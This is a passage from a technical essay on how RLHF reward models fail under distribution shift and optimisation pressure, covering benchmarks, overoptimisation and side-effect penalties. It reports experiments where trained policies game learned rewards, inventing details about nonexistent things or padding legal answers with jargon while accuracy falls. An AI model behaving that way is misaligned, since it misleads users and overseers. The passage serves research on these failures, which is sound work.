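The energy score was higher for a randomly chosen unfamiliar pair than for a randomly chosen familiar one 72.8% of the time when only the answers were translated, 63.1% when only the prompts were, and 77.1% when both were. Chance would give 50%. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified about 71% of the other when only the prompts or only the answers were translated, and 60% when both were. A filter based on the energy score would therefore either miss most of the unfamiliar text or discard most of the familiar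 text. One reason may be that the energy score depends on the overall level of the reward model's scores, which Bradley-Terry training does not fix.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they adjust the language model itself so that the chosen answers in the data become more likely and the rejected ones less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. The result still contains a reward function, which one can read off from the probabilities:

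r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

This is the same logarithm as in the KL penalty. If training made an answer 100 times as likely and β is 0.03, the answer's implicit reward is 0.14.

Lin and colleagues compared this implicit reward with an ordinary explicit reward model. They trained both on the same preference dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They repeated this with three language models and three training datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, so neither was clearly better there. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. Across those datasets, they report that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by a mean of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

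The disadvantage appeared when each shift was tested separately. For prompt shift, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the same people labelled both sets. For response shift, the prompts stayed the same, but Llama 3 models wrote new answers and GPT-4 judged them. One conjecture cited in the paper is that learning to write preferred answers, as DPO requires, is harder than learning to recognise them.

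The difference also affected the policies. In iterative DPO, the language model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and the language model trains on those labels. Before this stage, Lin and colleagues' policy won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4, corrected for answer length. After two rounds, it won 13.9% with an explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. The models were small (2 to 7 billion parameters) and the test measured helpfulness, so the size of the effect on harmful behaviour is unknown.

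### Current benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a bad one, drawn from chat, safety and reasoning tasks, and the reward model must score the good answer higher. The best models soon passed 95%, partly because of how the test was built. In every maths item, the correct answer had its result in a box and the incorrect one had it under a heading, so a model could choose correctly from the formatting alone.

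Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the items in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. They paraphrased the text, introduced typing errors, translated it into Spanish and back, put harmful requests inside known jailbreak prompts, and swapped the two maths formats. The format swap alone cut one leading model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Some of the more adversarial changes pushed models' accuracy below chance.

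They also trained a reward model with an extra penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. In the table, "altered" is the average over all the changes.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
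| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made every drop in accuracy smaller, including drops from changes the model had not been trained on, and policies that used the robust model won up to 59% of comparisons against policies that used the standard one. On safety, however, the robust model was less accurate than the standard one both before and after the changes, and its drop was smaller because it started lower. Paraphrasing is one of the mildest changes a user can make, yet it lowered the standard model's accuracy on safety by 11.8 points, compared with 5 to 7 elsewhere. Some paraphrases may have softened a harmful request, since Wu and colleagues do not guarantee that paraphrases keep the exact meaning.

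Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench. The newer benchmark is harder to score well on by memorising prompts or guessing. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and each prompt normally comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Its six parts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions such as "answer without the letter u", maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested language-model judges on five of the six parts in June 2026.

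The highest overall score in its published table is 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It scores 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on staying on topic, but only 66.3% on following exact instructions. General chatbots can also act as judges, and the best one in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 79.5%. The chatbots in the table date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

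Changing the language still lowers accuracy, though probably by less than in 2023. *M-RewardBench* (2024) translated the original benchmark into 23 languages. Its ten best models all lost accuracy on the hard chat questions, by 5.96% on average. *CroCo* (2026) ran newer models on the same test, and both a Skywork reward model and a Qwen chatbot acting as judge beat the earlier baselines.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

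Benchmark scores, like held-out accuracy, are only a rough guide to which reward model will train the best policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. That paper was introducing a rival benchmark, but later evidence also suggests that scores are an imperfect guide. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but calls them only "helpful" for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a reward model built from a different family of language models than the policy could do much worse than its score suggested.

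*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account from a large training project, NVIDIA's training of a series of reasoning models. The researchers fitted reward models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest learned from 82,000 comparisons. When they gave the policy prompts unlike those in the comparisons, the reward became misleading, and training often became unstable or collapsed. They therefore used only prompts from the reward model's training data, and left out maths and competitive programming, where programs could check the answers. In an early run that kept the maths prompts, the policy's score on a maths competition fell by 2%.

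This protects the training run by avoiding the shift. Users will still send other prompts, and the policy has to generalise to those from the behaviour that the reward model scored on the training prompts.

Larger reward models were more reliable on unfamiliar answers. The smallest scored 92.0% on RewardBench and the largest 95.2%, but they differed much more in training. The policy trained with the smallest model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. With the smallest model and a KL penalty, training ran for 350 steps before it collapsed. Wang and colleagues extended this to 950 steps by changing how they averaged the loss and by squeezing each group of scores into the range −1 to 1, so that one extreme score could not dominate. With the largest model, a different policy trained stably without a KL penalty or any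 of the other measures.

They conclude that a low RewardBench score usually predicts a poor policy, but that small differences between scores above 90% are not informative. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to reject a poor reward model, but not to choose between good ones.

Training also exposed a weakness that the average score had hidden. After this stage, the policies' scores on a test of exact instructions fell by 12 to 21 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model, which favoured qualities that people like even when they conflicted with strict instructions. Nearly all the leading reward models in *RewardBench 2* also score lowest on exact instructions. NVIDIA's team corrected the drop with a further round of training in which a program checked each instruction. This was possible because the instructions were explicit and a program can count words,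 but most harms can't be checked this way.

Unfamiliar inputs can also help by accident. When a policy reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning, the reward model had to score an unfinished text unlike any in its training data. It usually gave a low score, which discouraged rambling. The reward model had not been trained to do this and could equally have given a high score.

### Two training remedies

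Mandal and colleagues try to prepare the reward model for a shift while it is still learning. Ordinary fitting minimises the average loss over the training comparisons. Their distributionally robust version minimises the loss on the worst mixture of comparisons within a distance ρ of the training data:

minimise over r: the largest loss of r on any distribution D with distance(D, training data) ≤ ρ

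In practice, the algorithm works on small batches. In a batch of ten comparisons, for example, each starts with a weight of 0.1. If ρ is 0.2, the algorithm may move a total weight of 0.2. It removes the two comparisons that the model predicts best and adds their weight to the one the model predicts worst, which now counts three times as much as before. The algorithm then takes an ordinary fitting step.

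Mandal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 400,000 comparisons and averaged the results of five runs. At the best setting, ρ = 0.2, the RewardBench average rose from 72.3% to 72.9%. The standard errors are about half a point, so this gain could be due to chance. Reasoning improved from 66.8% to 71.4%, safety stayed at 81%, and hard chat fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Larger values of ρ gave much worse results, with safety falling to 71.2% at ρ = 0.4.

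The paper also reports a gain of 23.4 points on one group of reasoning questions, but this was probably due to chance. The gain comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4, where the five-run average for reasoning was 52.1%, well below the 66.8% of standard training.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the form of the reward instead. Their model describes each answer by a list of factors θ, which it learns for itself, and multiplies them by a list of weights Φ that is the same for all answers:

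r = θ·Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

None of these numbers can be negative, and the method starts by assuming that most of them are close to zero. It also learns a range of plausible values for each number. A factor keeps a large weight only if it helps to explain many choices, so superficial features should lose influence. This seems to work for answer length. On a test where the rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

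The method developed by Duan and colleagues mostly helps weak reward models trained on little data. With a small model and 40,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 70.3% to 83.6% on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and from 59.9% to 80.9% on RewardBench's safety questions. InfoRM, an older method that also filters out irrelevant features, did about as well, with 83.9% and 79.5%. When Duan and colleagues applied their method to an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was already strong, the RewardBench average rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%, and safety accuracy slipped from 92.7% to 92.6%.

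They then trained two policies and reported average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models on eight general tests. However, the averages printed for the starting models do not match their individual scores. Recalculating from the individual scores gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points, and two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia quiz. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, human experts preferred the first policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time. This comparison is encouraging but small, and it doesn't test for harm.

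Neither remedy adds human judgments. In principle, the distance ρ in Mandal and colleagues' formula would allow for comparisons that nobody collected, but the algorithm can only reweight those in the batch. If no comparison involves a broken vase, tripling the weight of the hardest one won't add a comparison that does. Duan and colleagues' method might even make a reward model more likely to miss a harm, because it pulls weights towards zero unless the data support them, and the data provide little support for a weight on a harm that decided only a few comparisons.

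### Harms outside the answer key

All these accuracy figures measure how often a reward model agrees with an answer key. People chose the prompts, collected the answers and decided which was best, so a harm they didn't think of or couldn't label does not affect the score.

The choices made in building a benchmark are often sensible but still leave gaps. *RewardBench 2* keeps its safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. This is because a test needs a correct answer, but it leaves out disputed cases, where a reward model's leanings would matter a lot. For factual accuracy, the benchmark labels an answer only when two language models independently agree on whether it is accurate. People spot-check the results, but a false answer that both models judge accurate can still be marked correct in the answer key.

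The format also hides harms that all the candidates share. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks the candidates, so if all four answers reveal the same private detail about someone, the model can get a perfect score by picking the best of them, without penalizing the leak.

Similar choices affect rewards that don't use comparisons. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a language model judges each answer using a fixed true-or-false question, and the probability of "true" serves as a safety signal for reinforcement learning. The question is whether the content meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. Its examples are instructions for violence, weapons, crime, self-harm and abuse, and hateful or harassing content. This definition could cover dangerous medical advice, but the examples point the judge towards deliberate misuse. The question also limits the judge to evaluating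 the answer alone. If the user's kidney disease appears only in the prompt, advice to take an ordinary painkiller will probably pass as harmless. An accuracy test that used the same question to label its answers would count that verdict as correct.

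## How optimisation turns a gap into a harm

Reinforcement learning always pushes a reward model's inputs towards higher scores, whereas translating a prompt or fogging a camera changes them in ways unrelated to the model's errors. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more common. Errors that underrate answers usually do less damage, because they only lead the policy to miss some good answers.

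*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model that can give three answers to a prompt. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score, which might reflect a confident tone. The spurious score is 0 for the first two answers and 1 for the third. The learned rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

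An ordinary accuracy check would hardly show this. If people compare pairs of answers from the starting model, only about 4% of the pairs include the third answer. Across the starting model's answers, the correlation between learned reward and true quality is 0.82.

When training balances the reward against a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). A smaller β means harder optimisation:

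| Policy | Share of the worst answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.03 | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light training helps, because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Harder training raises one answer's share of the reward model's inputs from 2% to more than half. The prompts and the reward model stayed the same, so the training caused the shift.

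Optimisation can turn a reward function's errors into harm only when those errors differ between answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of adding the same constant to every true reward. All the scores are then wrong, but the ranking is unchanged, so picking the best of N answers by score does no systematic damage.

### Retraining on a frozen reward

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy they trained alongside it. This can be misleading, because the reward model keeps getting new comparisons of that policy's behaviour. A new policy starts from random behaviour and may visit states the comparisons never covered.

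McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model and a policy together, froze the reward model, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and compared the two policies' true returns. They used a computer to generate the preferences from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, so unpredictable human judgements could not affect the results.

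An experiment in HalfCheetah, the running-robot task where Tien and colleagues found no failure, collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. It varied only how long the first policy trained between rounds, for a total of 1 to 8 million steps. Each setting was run ten times, and five new policies were trained on each frozen reward. With more training between rounds, the first policy earned higher true returns, but the new policies earned lower ones.

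The likely reason is the mix of clips used in the comparisons. With 8 million steps, the first policy improved quickly, so most of the clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from good to bad behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the first reward model learned fine distinctions between good runs but little about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy needs to learn. If so, a policy that improves quickly can make its reward model worse at scoring bad behaviour.

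This effect may not be general. In a 10-by-10 grid world, longer training between rounds did not significantly hurt the new policies, although the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps. HalfCheetah's true reward is also very simple, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the cause may differ in harder tasks.

McKinney and colleagues' second experiment used a larger grid split into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns true reward for staying in the inside room. Policies that learned alongside the reward model mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room, and the reward model's scores for it were largely arbitrary. Some outside squares scored higher than any inside square. When new policies were trained on a frozen reward model of this kind, some did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much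 worse and earned almost no true reward.

They then replaced the single reward model with the average of five, each fitted to a different resampling of the comparisons. The first policies performed about as well as before, and all the new policies now did at least as well as them. The five networks rarely overrate the same unfamiliar square, so averaging reduces the overestimates. If their errors were independent, the typical error would fall to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its former size.

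A developer who needs only the first policy can discard the reward model and ignore these failures. The failures matter when someone reuses the reward model to train a newer policy, perhaps with a different network or a stronger algorithm.

"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" had already used this test in 2018. It froze its learned rewards and trained new agents on them, and some rewards that had accompanied good behaviour in the original agents failed to produce it in the new ones. But the paper spent only half a page on the test and didn't examine what made the failures more or less likely.

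### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the best-known account of the problem in language models. They could not ask people to score millions of answers, so they used a second reward model, which the policy never trained on, as the true reward. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the learned reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the starting model, while the second model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton repeated the experiment with reward models of several sizes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the two scores as the measure of overoptimisation.

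A more capable policy can widen the gap. McKinney and colleagues describe experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which a larger policy sometimes earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one. Those rewards were written by hand, but the same could apply to learned ones. There is also evidence that reward models are least reliable when scores are highest. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that their reward model became worse at predicting which of two answers people preferred as the answers' scores rose.

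Newer work confirms this pattern but also describes exceptions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO also degrades when the policy moves far from its starting point. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the degradation, but each round helps less than the last. For methods that select among finished answers, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other possible curves besides a rise followed by a fall, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

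### Recent experiments with language models

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the improvement in learned reward is real. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, using the average of two stronger reward models as the reference. They put all the scores on a common scale and calculated

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in reference score) / (gain in learned reward)

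If the learned reward rises by 1 point and the reference score by 0.6, the unsupported share of the gain is 40%. In one run, this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Across four pairings of policy and reward model, it ended between 41% and 66%.

The reference score levelled off instead of collapsing. With the usual KL penalty, it fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. In a single exploratory run with the penalty at a fifth of its usual strength, it fell by 0.067. In a test where the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, increasing the training data from 5,000 to 80,000 comparisons cut the unsupported share from 42% to 17%.

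A harm can grow even when the average stays flat. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. The honest reply is that the model can't verify them. After reinforcement learning with a reward model built on Qwen, the Qwen model invented details 97% of the time, up from 83%, and the Llama model did so 100% of the time, up from 95%.

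Training with a reward model built on Llama cut the figures to 17% and 30%, but those policies also failed to answer 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen-based one gave higher scores to confident specifics and the Llama-based one to the appearance of diligence, so policies learned to produce whichever their reward model scored higher.

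In the same experiment, both reward models gave about the same reward to replies that adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user as to replies that did not, although the reference scores for adopting it were much lower. Training hardly changed how often the policies adopted the wrong answer. It did make confident invention nearly universal, because the learned reward gave that fault a positive weight.

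These policies are far smaller than current commercial chatbots. The reference reward is also learned, so it may share errors with the rewards under test. Language models from another family agreed with the reference on about 86% of a set of comparisons.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much steeper fall in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

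The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007, so a developer who watched only that figure would have had little warning. If it is a per-token average, as is common in training logs, the total for a 300-token answer would be about 2, which is not negligible.

### A theorem on omitted attributes

Silence becomes more dangerous when causing the harm frees up something that the policy can use to earn reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this situation. Its main example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. Attention and screen space are limited, so the attributes have to satisfy

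A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore settle for revenue plus engagement (A + B) as the reward, which is a proxy, a score used in place of the true one.

Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 7). The squares add up to 93, so there is a little room to spare. The table follows one possible path, on which the two rewarded attributes rise together and the other two later shrink in proportion:

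| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 2.7 | 2.7 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first steps use up spare capacity and harm nothing. Then revenue and engagement grow while diversity and well-being shrink, which at first raises true utility because the two rewarded attributes are scarce. True utility nearly reaches its maximum of 20, which the system could reach with 5 of each attribute. After that the proxy keeps rising but true utility falls, because each further step loses more utility from diversity and well-being than it gains from revenue and engagement.

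Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

Their main theorem says when the result is arbitrarily bad. It assumes that:

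- true utility and the proxy are continuous, and each always rises when one of its attributes rises;
- the constraint is continuous, and raising any attribute uses up some of the shared room;
- the proxy leaves out at least one attribute and never changes;
- the system pushes the proxy all the way to its upper limit, or without end if it has none;
- for every level of utility u, the set of states that are possible and worth at least u is compact, which here means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.

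Under these conditions, optimisation ends with true utility at or below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The last of these conditions is also necessary. Without it, the system can maximise some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns and rising costs in every attribute satisfy this condition, given some technical restrictions on how the attributes combine.

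### How far the theorem's assumptions hold

In the recommender example, the floor of 0 limits the damage. Fully optimising the same proxy from a poor starting point such as (2, 2, 2, 2) would still raise the value from 8 to 14.1. If well-being counted three times as much as the other attributes, the original starting point would be worth 31 and the final state still 14.1. The size of the harm therefore depends on how low an omitted attribute can go and how much it matters, and neither can be inferred from the proxy.

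The most important assumption is that attributes compete for shared resources. This is plausible for a recommender, where a slot that goes to clickbait can't go to anything else. It is less plausible for a robot moving a box. Breaking a vase on the shortest route saves time, but breaking one in the far corner saves nothing, so a reward that ignores vases gives the robot no reason to go there. Some attributes may even improve together, as when clearer writing pleases readers and makes errors easier to spot.

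Wang and colleagues' results fit this reading. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion earned their policies almost no extra reward, so its omission from the reward models did not make it more common. Training is likely to make an omitted harm more common if causing it would save the policy time, effort or space, or win it approval, and a developer can check any omitted harm for these advantages.

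Real systems also rarely optimise to the limit, and stopping halfway through the table would have given almost the best possible outcome. But the proxy rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop. Learned rewards don't always omit an attribute completely, either. A reward model built on a language model probably gives some weight to most things people write about, and the theorem does not cover a weight that is too small.

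### Updating the proxy

If a system could hold every omitted attribute fixed, as impact penalties try to do, gains in a suitable proxy would equal gains in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to have a person look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either set a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the system off.

Regular check-ins alone guarantee very little. Between check-ins, the system could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest choice would be to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add assumptions. The system must be efficient, meaning it never lowers an omitted attribute unless it uses the freed resources for the proxy. It must also change the world slowly relative to the time between check-ins, and the utility and constraint functions must be smooth, with diminishing returns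 and rising resource requirements.

The person then chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the resources it uses. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for well-being, so A + B is a good proxy. Near the starting point, any efficient change that raises the proxy must also raise true utility. On the path in the table, this guarantee ends when revenue and engagement reach the same value as diversity, at about 4.8. True utility is already close to 20 by then, and it soon begins to fall if the designers keep the old proxy.

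The proof requires the person to see all the attributes and know how much each one matters, which is the hardest part. Designers who have never considered community well-being will not add it at any check-in. Christiano and colleagues partly apply this remedy by collecting comparisons throughout training, but their method has the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues tested a way to bring better judgments into training without rebuilding the reward model. They audited a random share of answers, replacing the learned reward with the reference score and subtracting a penalty if the learned reward had been far too high. When they audited a smaller share, they raised the penalty to keep the expected penalty the same. Without audits, language-model judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. Auditing 20% of answers with a small penalty raised this to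 71.4%, but auditing 2% with a penalty ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%.

Using the lower score of two reward models gave 61.4%, which is worse than no correction. So although averaging five reward models worked in the two-room grid, not every way of combining them does.

### Limits from data coverage

The coverage of the training data also limits how far the learned reward can be from the true one after optimisation. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

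|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ K × √L

where both averages are over the policy's answers. L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. K is a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more common some answers have become:

K = √( Σ p(y)² / q(y) )

Here q(y) is an answer's share of the training distribution and p(y) is its share of the policy's output, with prompts included in the same way. If the two distributions are identical, K is 1.

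Suppose a kind of answer makes up 1% of the training distribution and 50% of the policy's output. Then K is √(0.25/0.01 + 0.25/0.99), or about 5. A reward model with a typical error (√L) of 0.05 in training could be off by an average of 0.25 after optimisation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a model that overrates the rare kind by 0.5 and scores everything else perfectly has a typical error of 0.05 in training and an average error of 0.25 on the policy's answers.

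The limit assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy never gives an answer that had zero probability in the training distribution, which would make K infinite. A developer usually can't calculate L, because it measures the error against the true reward, which preference labels don't provide. Tang and colleagues also show that K is at most the product of one coefficient for changes in the prompts and another for changes in the answers, so moderate shifts in both can combine into a large one.

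The KL penalty does not appear in this limit because it affects the learned and true objectives equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. It can help only by keeping p close to q, and a small KL divergence does not ensure a small K. If training raises the probability of a kind of answer from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but K is about 10.

Tang and colleagues' full result covers two further sources of error. The first comes from evaluating the policy on a finite number of prompts and answers, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The second comes from clipping extreme values, which developers often do when they estimate the KL penalty. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but changes the objective, and more data does not remove the resulting error.

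Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a bound on the gap between a trained policy and the best one. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would halve it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the training prompts gradually cover the directions in which those features vary. Because they also assume that the true reward is available during training, their result covers new prompts but not a reward model that misses a harm.

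### What a KL penalty can guarantee

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and finds that whether a KL penalty can make up for the error depends on how common extreme errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An error is heavy-tailed if large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential function. It is light-tailed if they become rare at least that fast. Suppose a policy behaves like the starting model except that it gives a small share of answers with enormous errors. The table compares a heavy tail, where one answer in t³ from the starting model has an error of at least t, with a light tail, where the proportion is e⁻ᵗ. In every row the policy gains about 1 point of average reward:

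| Error in the rare answers | Their share of the policy's output | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can get the same extra reward for a smaller and smaller penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that the learned reward can then grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies ends up no higher than under the starting model. The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing.

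They also prove that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence means that bad answers are no more likely than good ones to get a large error. This probably doesn't hold for language models, since a reward model that rewards a confident tone makes its largest errors on confident falsehoods.

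Optimisation can fail even when the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes random errors on middling ones. These errors vary so widely that almost all the highest scores go to middling answers that were overrated by chance. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings the true reward back to its starting average.

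Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open-source reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although random text gave an ambiguous result for the larger model. They also used a search algorithm to find texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

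In these models, the KL penalty would guard against that kind of exploit. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the models are small and old by current standards. Light tails also don't explain the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is that errors and true quality are not independent, and a KL penalty offers no general guarantee against that.

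A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, for example by clipping every score to between −1 and 1. But if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, the cap creates a new gap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades stocks. If its reward is capped, a trade that bankrupts the firm may reduce the reward by no more than an ordinary bad day does.

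## Side effects that the task reward does not score

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the reward did not score. Breaking the vase in the box-moving example is a side effect, because the robot could have carried the box around it.

Some tasks require irreversible damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the robot can't make the omelette without breaking the eggs. A useful method has to stop the robot from breaking the vase while still letting it break the eggs.

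Side effects also differ from exploiting the score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, policies earned reward directly by inventing details about towns that do not exist. The robot gets no reward for breaking a vase itself, but doing so saves time, which is the trade-off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, further restrict the term to side effects that would remain if the agent followed the best possible policy for its reward. This excludes a robot hitting the vase because it is still learning to steer, which more training may fix. If the best policy for the task reward involves hitting the vase, more training on that reward makes the robot hit it more reliably.

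### Why a list of forbidden changes falls short

A designer who notices the broken vase can add a penalty for it. The next room may contain a laptop cable or a sleeping cat, and each needs its own penalty. Lindner and colleagues divide the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is relatively easy to write because the task is the reason for building the agent. The environment part has to cover everything else the agent could affect.

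In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that anyone who describes an action to a machine must also specify what the action leaves unchanged. Moving a box, for example, does not change the colour of the walls, and the list of such facts has no obvious end. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that a designer who wants no side effects would need a similarly endless list of things the agent should leave unchanged. In practice designers add penalties after they see bad behaviour, so they miss side effects that nobody has seen or foreseen.

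A reward model leaves the people who compare clips to identify harmful side effects, and they may never see a clip in which a vase breaks. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues thought it unclear how well an agent could learn general caution from human feedback, since that would depend on how varied the settings that people judged were. They wanted a penalty that a computer could calculate from the environment, without anyone naming the harm first.

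Such an impact penalty has three parts:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world against which the agent's effects are measured, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets how heavily that deviation is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through it, but the penalty for breaking eggs doesn't outweigh the large reward for an omelette. The formula doesn't test whether damage is necessary, so the robot would still break the vase if the way around it were long enough.

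A strict rule that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable would be less flexible, because it would forbid making the omelette no matter how much people want it.

### Relative reachability

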